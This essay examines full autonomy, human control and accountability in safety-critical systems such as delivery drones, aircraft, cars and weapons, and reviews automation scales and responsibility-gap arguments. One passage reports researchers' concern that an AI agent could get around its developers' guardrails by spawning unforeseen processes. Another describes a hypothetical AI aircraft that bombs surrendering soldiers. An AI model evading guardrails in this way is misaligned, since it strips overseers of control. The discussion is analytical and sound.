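# Full autonomy and accountability in safety-critical domains

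## What do full autonomy, human control and accountability mean?

Full autonomy, in the strict sense, means that no person is able to intervene while a machine acts. Most machines described as autonomous do not meet this definition, because someone can still override them. The difference matters most in safety-critical fields such as aviation, medicine, nuclear power, railways and roads, where a failure can kill or badly injure people. These fields have long relied on a pilot, surgeon or controller who could step in when something went wrong, and who would have to explain afterwards what they did or failed to do. Without that person, it is unclear whether anyone controls the machine or is accountable for what it does. A loss of human control does not automatically mean a loss of accountability, and much of the argument over fully autonomous systems is about how closely the two are connected.

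### One drone, flown three ways

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone across a town. On Monday a remote pilot steers the drone from a ground station using a video link. On Tuesday the drone flies the route by itself while a person watches it on a screen and can change its course, send it home or order it to land. On Wednesday it flies the same route on the same software, but nobody can change what it does until it lands.

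The operator is the organisation that runs the system, as distinct from the individual at the controls, so the company is the operator on all three days. The person watching on Tuesday is a supervisor. Both she and the pilot have operational control, which is the ability to direct, correct or stop a system while it is running. She has it even if she never touches a key all day. Only Wednesday's flight is fully autonomous. British law also treats a flight as autonomous only if no remote pilot is able to intervene, as the Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026).

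Tuesday's and Wednesday's flights differ in what people can do about the drone's actions, even if the drone itself is the same. A zone without human control is the set of situations and periods in which a fully autonomous system acts and no one can change what it does. All of Wednesday's flight lies in such a zone, but a zone can be much smaller than a whole flight. If Tuesday's radio link fails for ninety seconds over the river, the drone spends those ninety seconds in a zone without human control, however the company describes the service.

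People still shape Wednesday's flight, but they do it before takeoff. Engineers designed and tested the drone, a regulator approved it, and someone at the company checked the weather and decided to launch. This is prior control, and two common instruments of it are operating limits and fallbacks. Operating limits are the stated places, conditions and tasks within which a system is approved to act; engineers call them the "operational design domain" or the "envelope". For the parcel drone, they might be a mapped corridor, daylight, a maximum wind speed and a maximum load. A fallback is the safe state a system must reach, or the safe manoeuvre it must perform, by itself when it fails or leaves those limits. A car can often stop at the roadside, but a drone with a dying battery needs something like a prepared landing site within reach or a parachute.

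Weather and other aircraft may push a flight outside limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the boundaries that designers and operators planned for. Today the pilot has to manage these conditions with whatever the aircraft offers. The framework adds that this becomes difficult or impossible once the pilot's tasks are autonomous. Wednesday's fallback therefore has to cope with some situations that nobody foresaw.

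### What the scales of automation measure

Engineers and regulators have drawn up several scales to describe how much a machine does on its own. The numbers on different scales are not comparable, because each scale measures something different.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the most widely cited scale, which has ten levels of sharing decisions between a person and a computer. At Level 1 the person does everything. From Level 2 to Level 4 the computer offers options, starting with a full set and narrowing to a single suggestion. At Level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at Level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From Level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the person is told afterwards. At Level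 10 the computer ignores the person altogether. The scale describes who decides and who is told, but not whether a person who learns of an action at Level 7 can still stop it, which is the most important question for a drone in flight.

For cars, the usual reference is the six-level scale of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver remains in charge, according to Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. At Levels 3 to 5, the automated system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 3 system still depends on a person who is ready to take over. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback but drives only within its operating limits, while a Level 5 system can drive in any conditions a competent human driver could handle.

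The SAE scale classifies cars by who does the driving and who has to respond when something goes wrong, not by whether someone outside the car can affect it. The 2021 revision added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", which one of its drafters counted among the more important changes when interviewed for SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A Level 4 taxi with an empty driver's seat may or may not have a remote operator who can influence it. Popular summaries label Level 5 "full autonomy", but a Level 5 car with a working stop button is not fully autonomous in the sense used here.

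The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a shorter scale for artificial intelligence in aviation, based on the relationship between the system and its human end user. As restated by EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, it runs as follows:

- **Level 0:** automation that gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the end user and no link to decisions.
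- **Level 1:** assistance to a person who is taking in information, analysing it or deciding.
- **Level 2:** cooperation or collaboration, in which the system decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** "advanced automation", with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The words "limited or no" make the top level broad. It includes a drone that nobody can reach, and may also include one whose supervisor can send it an occasional correction. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 is equally broad, covering operations where the human is either remotely present or not present at all.

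The FAA's scheme comes closest to isolating human control. It classifies tasks instead of aircraft because the FAA considers broad terms like "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for deciding what to require of a system. The criteria are whether the automation can do the task, whether a pilot must supervise, and whether a pilot could do the task instead.

| FAA category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must a pilot supervise? | Can a pilot perform the task? |
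|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, and it must do so in all possible conditions | No | No |

On an ordinary day, the last two categories could look identical from the ground, because in both the machine does the job and nobody watches. When alternative automation reaches conditions it cannot handle, the pilot performs the task. Autonomous automation has no person to take over, so the FAA requires it to identify and carry out appropriate behaviour reliably in every possible operational condition. This demand is severe, and it applies however simple or sophisticated the software is.

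### High automation with and without control

Because the FAA's categories apply to tasks, a piloted aircraft can contain an autonomous component. Most modern jet engines have a digital controller that sets fuel flow and power output. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a NASA technical memorandum by Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025), uses this controller as an example of a system with the human "out of the loop". There is no manual override, and if the controller fails, the engine fails. By the FAA's test, metering fuel is autonomous but the flight is not, since the pilot still chooses how much thrust to call for and where to go. Even the memorandum's out-of-the-loop category lets the human end the function, which is not possible with Wednesday's drone.

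Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that single-line scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's have misled designers into thinking that more automation always means less human control. He proposes treating automation and human control as two separate dimensions. A modern camera scores high on both because it automates a great deal while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. An airbag is highly automatic, and the driver has no control over when it fires. A land mine scores low on both because it contains almost no automation and nobody directs it once it is in the ground.

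The land mine shows that a machine need not be advanced to lack human control, while the camera shows that an advanced machine can leave a person in control. Neither example proves that a designer can always combine advanced automation with human control, and Shneiderman does not claim this. He accepts that a person has no time to intervene in the operation of airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. For these he asks instead for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use, which are forms of prior control.

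Formal power to intervene can also be of little use. Shneiderman cites the automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, which figured in two fatal crashes. The manual did not describe the function, and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. They had formal command of the aircraft but lacked the knowledge they needed to override this function. Operational control must therefore mean that a particular person is able to intervene at the time, with enough information and time to do so.

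### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

In ordinary speech, people use words such as authority, responsibility and accountability almost interchangeably to describe what passes from people to the machine when a drone flies itself. Lacher and colleagues take definitions of these three terms from ASTM, a standards organisation. Authority is the power or right to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility is the obligation to complete an assigned task successfully. Accountability is the duty to answer for what the responsible party did or failed to do.

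On Wednesday the drone's software has the authority to swerve around a crane, because the company delegated it. Lacher and colleagues hold that responsibility can also be delegated to a fully automated system, while accountability must stay with human beings, individually or as an organisation. But it is strange to place a duty on a piece of equipment, and the FAA, which warns against personifying automation at all, assigns responsibilities only to manufacturers, pilots and operators. It is clearer to say that the machine performs the task and that some person or organisation keeps the duty to see it done. Philosophers often use "responsible" to mean fairly open to praise or blame, but an engineer who calls the software "responsible for separation" does not mean it in that sense.

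The second half, that accountability stays with people, is a rule the memorandum sets, not a finding about machines. An authority can always name someone as accountable, even someone who could not have affected the outcome. Lacher and colleagues recognise this and want accountability to attach at the point where a human could affect what happened, which for Wednesday's drone is before take-off.

They break accountability into three questions: who answers, to whom, and for what. They apply these questions to "automated self-separation", in which software keeps aircraft clear of one another with no pilot or controller as backup. In that case, they expect accountability to shift from pilots and controllers towards the operator, which would answer to the regulator for the measured performance of its system.

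The same questions apply to the parcel drone. On Monday the pilot answers for the steering and the company for having trained the pilot. On Wednesday there is no pilot, so the company answers for more: keeping the drone in repair, staying inside the operating limits and deciding to launch. "For what" is the hardest of the three questions to answer. An operator that answers for every outcome carries a very different burden from one that answers only for meeting a stated standard, since a fatal accident could happen even when the standard is fully met. Lacher and colleagues say that clear answers are necessary for a regulator's approval but may not be sufficient.

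Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without accountability, or accountability without it. The Law Commission notes that UK aviation law makes aircraft operators strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. If the drone falls through a greenhouse roof, the company must therefore compensate the owner even if it did nothing wrong, though the owner may not get an explanation. If the drone instead misses a helicopter by a few metres, nobody has a loss to claim for, but the regulator may demand a full account and ground the fleet. In the United States, aviation rules determine who answers to the regulator, while the civil courts decide who pays compensation.

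### Acceptable to whom?

Compensation matters less where the harm cannot be repaired. Shneiderman contrasts life-critical systems with trading algorithms, which have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers with good records can often repair such damage. Life-critical systems also act fast, but their consequences may be irreversible. The decision to let these systems operate therefore matters more, and it nearly always depends on what is judged "acceptable". The FAA, for instance, wants the rigour of its safety checks to match the acceptable risk for the operation.

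A claim that a fully autonomous system is "acceptably safe" is incomplete unless it specifies who has accepted the risk and on whose behalf. When a drone delivers a parcel, the customer accepts a little risk for the sake of speed, and the company accepts the chance of a lawsuit in return for revenue. A family whose home lies under the route is exposed to the risk without having accepted it, and gains nothing. In practice a regulator accepts the risk for them, and its judgement can be corrected. Lacher and colleagues trace the chain of accountability in the United States from the FAA to Congress and from Congress to the voting public; after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress changed how the FAA certifies aircraft. EASA lists societal acceptance and public confidence as a separate theme, alongside the technical evidence that a system works. A drone with a flawless test record could satisfy its engineers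 and its insurer and still be unacceptable to the people it flies over.

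## Does full autonomy leave a zone without human control?

The family under the drone's route objects to Wednesday's flight because nobody can stop the drone once it is in the air, and no test record can resolve that objection.

1. A machine is fully autonomous only if no person is able to intervene while it acts.
2. A person has operational control of a machine only while able to intervene.
3. So nobody has operational control of a fully autonomous machine while it acts.
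4. Every operation takes some time and can affect something. So every fully autonomous operation contains a stretch that no human controls.

The first two lines are definitions, and the third follows from them. The fourth is less secure because it omits the word "operational". It follows only if directing, correcting or stopping a running machine is the only way to control it, and much of the dispute is about whether it is.

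### The line in British law

British law on uncrewed aircraft distinguishes autonomous from remotely piloted flight, drawing the line where the first premise does. The Law Commission (2024) traced the definition of an "autonomous operation" to article 2(17) of the UK regulation on uncrewed aircraft, and its final report of May 2026, *Aviation Autonomy*, recommends keeping that distinction.

Some people in the industry expect a new job to emerge, that of a "flight supervisor" who would oversee several aircraft flown by software and step in only occasionally. The Commission concluded that this person would be a remote pilot, because someone who overrides an aircraft only by exception is still able to override it. It decided against creating a separate legal role because nobody could yet say how the role would differ from a remote pilot's, and because the existing term fits the Chicago Convention,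 the treaty on which international aviation law rests. As a result, a flight needs very little human involvement to count as remotely piloted, and it counts as autonomous only when that involvement is impossible.

The legal boundary does not quite match the zone without human control, because the law classifies operations while the argument concerns periods of time. Tuesday's drone legally has a remote pilot, but she can do nothing during the ninety seconds without a radio link. A company might also want to switch between the two modes deliberately, with a pilot for take-off and landing and none in between. The current regulation does not address such switching, and the Commission found too little information to recommend a general change. If the Government permits switching, the Commission wants the rules to specify who is legally responsible before, during and after each transition.

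A person may also have the legal power to intervene but be unable to use it in practice. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compare two imaginary weapons. With both, a person defines the possible targets in advance, and the weapon picks the specific one. Nobody can then override Weapon A, but Weapon B's operator has a very short time to veto the attack. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether that is enough to count as human control.

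Safety engineer John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. Their knowledge should also come from a source other than the machine, or they may simply click "OK" whenever it proposes something. If Weapon B's operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation but has only three, she has no more operational control than Weapon A's operator. The same is true of a remote pilot with twenty drones when two of them need her at once. The zone without human control can therefore be larger than the law's definition suggests.

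### Control exercised in advance

McDermid nevertheless holds that human control is always possible. Where people cannot override a system, they control it by deciding whether to let it operate. They should let it operate only if they are confident enough that it will behave safely, legally and ethically. How they gain that confidence depends on whether the system can safely stop.

If a system can safely stop at once, engineers can build in an automated off switch. Computerised stock markets, for example, suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range. The people who approve the system need evidence that the switch detects trouble reliably and acts fast enough. Other systems have to keep working until they reach what McDermid calls a "minimum risk state", the end point of a fallback. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, but a ship may need several days to reach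 port. These systems are the hardest to assure because they must keep operating safely while part of them is failing. McDermid counts all of these as human control, though he accepts that the control becomes less direct from one to the next.

Governments rely on the same distinction, under other names. Firlej and Taeihagh examined American policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles and identified two kinds of control, direct and indirect. Under direct control, a person operates the system continuously or can override it, on the spot or remotely. Indirect control, or control by design, consists mainly of the testing and verification that make a system predictable. It can also include ethical rules for unavoidable accidents, though regulators had hardly begun to develop them.

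The best argument that indirect control is more than a poor substitute for direct control comes from American defence policy. A 2012 Department of Defense directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American officials deliberately avoided the word "control". They argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike has full control but exercises almost no judgment. A designer who spends months deciding what a weapon may attack might exercise much more judgment.

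But prior control can also be weak. The same directive let officials waive both the testing requirements and the override function in cases of "urgent military operational need", which it did not define. In those cases, only the legal review of the weapon was still required. Firlej and Taeihagh add that engineers cannot exhaustively test software that keeps learning in use, so designers have less prior control over machines that adapt more.

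Whether prior control is enough is especially contentious when the machine may kill on purpose. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions written before an autonomous weapon is deployed. The chapter also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. Instructions written beforehand could not meet the demand for timely intervention.

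The company can prevent a crash by grounding the parcel drone in high wind, as surely as a pilot can by landing early. But someone may have put up a wedding marquee on the landing field that morning. The engineers' prior control covers the marquee if they thought of tents or gave the drone a general ability to recognise an obstructed field. If they did neither, Monday's pilot would see it and turn away, but on Wednesday nobody could act on it. Prior control is limited to the kinds of situation people have imagined, so operational control is what lets someone respond when a different kind arises. The fourth line of the argument is therefore false as it stands, but restoring the word "operational" makes it true.

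### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Another reply is that designers need not create the zone at all. It draws on Shneiderman's chart, which plots automation and human control as separate dimensions. Bicycles and pianos are high on control and low on automation. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Pacemakers and airbags are high on automation and low on control, while elevators and cameras are high on both.

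People still control where elevators go, for example, even though software has replaced the human operator. The software moves the car, coordinates it with others in the building and keeps the doors shut between floors. Passengers choose where to go and can follow the car's progress on a display, and firefighters can override the normal program.

Shneiderman also compares four ways of giving a patient morphine. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated machine could vary the dose using body sensors, but those sensors do not measure the patient's pain. A hand trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose suitable doses, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps. It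 is the most automated of the four, and it gives the patient far more control than the drip.

These examples refute the idea that more automation always means less control, but the zone argument does not depend on that idea. Its premises concern only whether anyone can intervene, not how much automation a machine has. Even the elevator has a small zone without human control. If a cable breaks, redundant safety systems keep the car from falling, and the passengers cannot control how. Shneiderman himself leaves airbags and pacemakers inside the zone.

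He also marks two danger areas at the edges of the chart. One is excessive automation, where he places the flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the other is excessive human control, where people can make deadly mistakes. Engineers guard against those mistakes by removing some options. For instance, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Because this inability to intervene is a safety feature, a zone without human control is not always a defect.

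Some later writers state the framework more strongly than Shneiderman did. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), the framework encourages designs that humans must be able to control. Shneiderman wrote that high control with high automation is "often, but not always" the goal. He also acknowledged that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Without them, two engineers could place the same car in different parts of the chart.

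The framework changes what a designer has to justify. An airbag has to fire before a driver could react, so nobody can reasonably complain that the driver has no veto. A parcel drone flies for many minutes, and a supervisor with a working link could often intervene in that time. If the company leaves out the link, it has to show that a link would be impractical or that a supervisor would make the flight no safer, rather than cite the sophistication of the software.

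### Is anything fully autonomous?

Some engineers and researchers argue that no machine is fully autonomous, so the first premise describes nothing that exists. At a 2026 aviation conference, Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, asked, "is anything fully autonomous? Should it be?" (Aerospace America, 2026). She said that nobody clears an aircraft for take-off with permission to go and do whatever it wants.

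Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* develops the point for weapons. The economist Herbert Simon held that human rationality is always "bounded" by limited knowledge and attention, and Schraagen thinks machine autonomy is bounded in a similar way. His standard of complete autonomy comes from a 2018 framework by Kaber, which requires that a machine be able to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and govern itself by defining its own goals. Kaber found no machine that met this standard outside known and static environments.

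Schraagen calls a weapon's selection and attack of targets "platform autonomy". He calls the wider decisions about what the weapon is for and which constraints apply "mission autonomy", which he regards as a human domain. Naval guns such as the Phalanx and Goalkeeper detect, track and fire at incoming threats by themselves once a crew member activates them. They were developed in the 1970s and use no artificial intelligence. Operators set the limits of speed and angle that define a threat, supervise the guns as they work and can physically disable them. Loitering munitions, which circle an area in search of a type of target such as a radar, also follow parameters that people have programmed.

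Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of autonomy. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator could override it. NATO's definition requires a system to function without outside intervention, within parameters set by programming. Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition Schraagen also reviews, emphasise a system's ability to change its internal states and perhaps the rules for changing them. A supervised naval gun meets the American definition but not Kaber's. Its crew can also disable it, so it is not fully autonomous in the sense that would leave a zone without human control.

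The zone argument applies even to machines that do not choose their own goals. Wednesday's drone flies a route that the company selected, inside limits that a regulator approved. It would completely fail Kaber's test of self-governance, yet no one can intervene during the flight. Schraagen shows that people decide how large the zone is and what the machine may do inside it, which is again prior control. Kaber's finding may also become outdated as machines improve, but people set the bounds of the drone's flight however capable it is.

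Schraagen considers it an oversimplification to look only at what happens after activation, and compares it to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by a badly organised hospital. He is right that an investigator should look at the whole organisation, but a better explanation of the error does not give anyone at the bedside the power to stop it. Pritchett's account of delegation raises the same difficulty. She says a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, whereas on Wednesday the company delegates authority that it cannot revoke until the drone has landed.

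### The case for refusing the zone

If the zone is real, one response is to refuse to create it. Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, has argued for limits on automation for more than a decade. In *Automation*, he complains that people keep asking whether they can automate a task when they should ask whether they ought to. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he observes that autonomous systems have less and less contact with any human controller, and concedes that this may be necessary. He wants designers to build constraints that favour human beings into these systems, and society to impose such constraints on them. He also wants practitioners to put users' concerns above technical and financial motives.

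Hancock doubted that society would respond. *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), a commentary on a later paper of his, reports that he expects machines to become truly independent agents in the near future, with great benefits and possibly existential dangers. Its author agrees with him that the growth of artificial intelligence is unstoppable. If so, limits are urgent and a complete refusal is unlikely. Constraints that designers build in are a form of prior control, so Hancock's call would not necessarily ground Wednesday's drone, but it would forbid the company to launch the drone without them.

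*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) notes that some AI researchers go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents (agents are software that carries out tasks over many steps). They argue that the more control people hand over, the more risk they run. An agent that can write and run new code can get around its developers' guardrails by creating processes they never foresaw. These researchers see benefits in partial autonomy but no clear benefit in giving up the last of human control. They point to 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake.

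The false alarm is good evidence for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. The people involved had time to check, and waiting was far safer than launching. With a pacemaker, no one has time to check each heartbeat, and waiting could kill the patient. The case for human control is strongest where an action is irreversible and delay does little harm, and it weakens as delay becomes more dangerous.

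Refusals of this kind also tend to use a narrower definition of full autonomy. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An airbag cannot develop its own objectives, and neither can a drone that follows a fixed route on fixed software. One could therefore accept all their conclusions and still allow the parcel flight. Ruling it out would require objecting to any period in which people cannot intervene, and that objection would also rule out airbags.

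Refusing autonomy in particular zones makes more sense. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) recommends restricting autonomy to contexts that people specify in advance. Its example is a defensive system that acts autonomously only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. If a system is both very destructive and too unpredictable, there may be no acceptable context, which makes the restriction a ban. A regulator could likewise approve a drone corridor over farmland but refuse one over a school.

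Human-factors researchers have also proposed allowing no zone without human control until the machine is ready for it. *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* argues that either a human or automation should control a task, because anything in between harms performance. It recommends that designers hold the technology back until it can take over completely. Unlike a permanent refusal, the principle favours a complete handover once the machine is good enough.

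### What people lose, and for how long

People control aircraft on several timescales, so "without human control" is too vague a description of Wednesday's flight. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) distinguishes four: automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change plans hour by hour, and managers decide on maintenance week by week. Even on Monday, no human controlled the millisecond adjustments. On Wednesday, people also can't steer the drone or change its plan until it lands. They still make the weekly decisions, so if the drone comes back with a damaged rotor or a record of near misses, the company can repair it, tighten its limits or ground the whole fleet.

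The zones in other machines differ just as much in what they cover and how long they last.

| Machine | What nobody can change while it acts | For how long | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Whether and how it fires | A fraction of a second | Its design, testing and recall |
| Jet engine's digital controller | How it meters fuel | The whole flight | How much thrust to call for and where to fly |
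| Mars rover | How it steers around the next obstacle | Until new instructions can arrive | Where it explores and how to handle equipment failures |
| Wednesday's drone | Its course, speed and landing | Until it lands | Whether to launch it, and within what limits |

The people at risk also lose a form of control, although they never operated the system. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls for a reasoned case that a system does not unduly constrain these people's autonomy, and it treats their rational control over the system separately from their physical control. The family under the route could not steer Monday's drone, but they could ring the company to report a child on the landing field, and the pilot could turn the drone away. On Wednesday the company could not act on such a call, even though it could still answer the phone.

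How long a system operates without human control is a poor guide to the danger. A drone that is out of reach for ninety seconds above a crowded street may be more dangerous than a ship that sails alone for three days across empty water. The drone could meet several situations its designers failed to consider, while the ship may meet none, and the drone has less time and room to recover from a mistake.

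## Can anyone answer for a system that no one controls?

If Wednesday's drone hurts someone, nobody could have stopped it at the time. Philosophers have argued about whether anyone can fairly take the blame in such cases since *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) claimed that some machines cause harms for which no person is morally responsible.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

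According to Matthias, the manufacturer of an ordinary device transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias bases both verdicts on a principle from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that blame is fair only if a person had suitable control. This means the person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

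Some accidents have always fallen outside this scheme. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Matthias fears that learning machines will make such cases common. Suppose the vehicle instead steers itself, using stored video of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each stretch was, and drives into a hole without any command from the technician. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the vehicle gathered on Mars. On Earth, a robot pet might learn that galloping saves its battery and run into a child.

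Matthias traces this loss of control through successive programming methods. A conventional programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only test it from the outside. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, often while already in use, so its designer has to permit errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

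In his argument, nobody can predict what the machine will do and nobody can intervene. Full autonomy involves only the second kind of lost control. Nobody can intervene when an airbag fires, but its makers know what it will do. A supervisor who can stop an unpredictable machine, and has time to see the danger, has no excuse for letting it continue. Wednesday's drone runs fixed software, so unlike the Mars vehicle, it does not learn while operating. It could still surprise its makers if that software includes a neural network trained beforehand.

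### A weapon with no one to put on trial

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

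The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, which would make it harder to blame them. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices reflect their work, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. He thinks it is fair to hold the commanding officer responsible for deaths caused by existing weapons, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may go astray. He thinks this stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it.

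Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier. He compares robot weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to bear responsibility themselves. In his view, respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for the decision to kill. He accepts that war produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

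Sparrow reserves autonomy for machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, a far more demanding standard than the one used here. He thinks a "fire and forget" missile raises no new ethical problem, even if nobody can call it back. For simpler machines like this, he places responsibility on whoever put them in a position to do harm. A parcel drone flying a route chosen by the company is also one of these simpler machines, so Sparrow's argument does not excuse the company.

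### The weakest step

Both arguments depend on the same reasoning. Blame requires knowledge and control. The makers and users of certain machines lack both when the harm occurs, and the machine itself cannot properly be blamed, so nobody can.

The argument is weakest in its claim that makers and users lack knowledge and control. They could not predict or prevent the particular act, but a drunk driver also cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit, and he may be unable to brake by the time he sees her. People blame him because he knew driving drunk was dangerous and chose to drive. Matthias considers such general knowledge in a footnote, where he imagines that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses the figure because it is no guarantee against errors, but fair blame does not require a guarantee. A company that knows one flight in ten thousand ends in an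 uncontrolled landing has the most important fact for deciding whether to launch.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies this reasoning to people who approve machines. A commander who deploys a system knowing it is unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. A manager or road safety official can also be culpable for letting a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

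Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers has the same weakness. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, point out that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by these children. Giving a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent, whether the tool is a rifle or a learner driver's car.

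Tracing blame back to an earlier decision does not always identify a culprit, because a reasonable decision can still end badly. Someone therefore has to say how much risk is reasonable.

### Blame and the tolerated failure rate

Simpson and Müller base their answer on a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system must reach. Setting it means weighing the cost of building the system, its value, the harm it does when it fails, and who suffers that harm. For a bridge, it might mean standing for 100 years and carrying vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too lax, and had no reason to know it, the responsibility is public. Nobody is responsible for the deaths if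 the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years and building it to survive such floods would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

With some products, a single failure does not show whether anyone is at fault. Simpson and Müller suppose a standard that allows at most one in 1,000 patients to hallucinate after taking Mefloquine, a malaria drug. Only figures for everyone who takes the drug can show whether it meets that standard. If one patient hallucinates, the maker may owe that patient compensation and still deserve no blame.

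Simpson and Müller divide the duties for robot weapons in the same way. Public authorities must regulate design and manufacture, engineers must build to the tolerance level, and commanders must stay within the specified conditions of use. Anyone who neglects their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. Some deaths could occur even if everyone did their part, and Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap". They accept the gap only if the risk falls on people fairly. To explain fairness, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which twenty million people each face a small risk of death and a government can change that risk in different ways.

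| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Help most people and endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

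The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the benefit of others. The fourth is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that robot weapons could resemble the fourth policy. The army that uses them removes its own soldiers from danger, and enemy civilians could face less risk than they would from human soldiers. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the risk to civilians be lower than with an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible.

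These conditions are harder to apply to parcel delivery, because human armies would be fighting anyway, while a drone flight might not otherwise happen. If Wednesday's flight replaces Monday's piloted one, the family under the route gains as long as the unsupervised drone crashes less often. If the company has opened a new route, the family faces a new risk and gets nothing in return, like the unlucky million in the third policy. Whether a drone with a given failure rate is acceptable could therefore depend on whether it replaces piloted flights.

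Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that society can accept some harms for which nobody is to blame. But they object that Simpson and Müller assume people can set a reasonable standard for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. They also fear that "as low as technologically feasible" would leave the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did enough when the public would disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on professional opinion.

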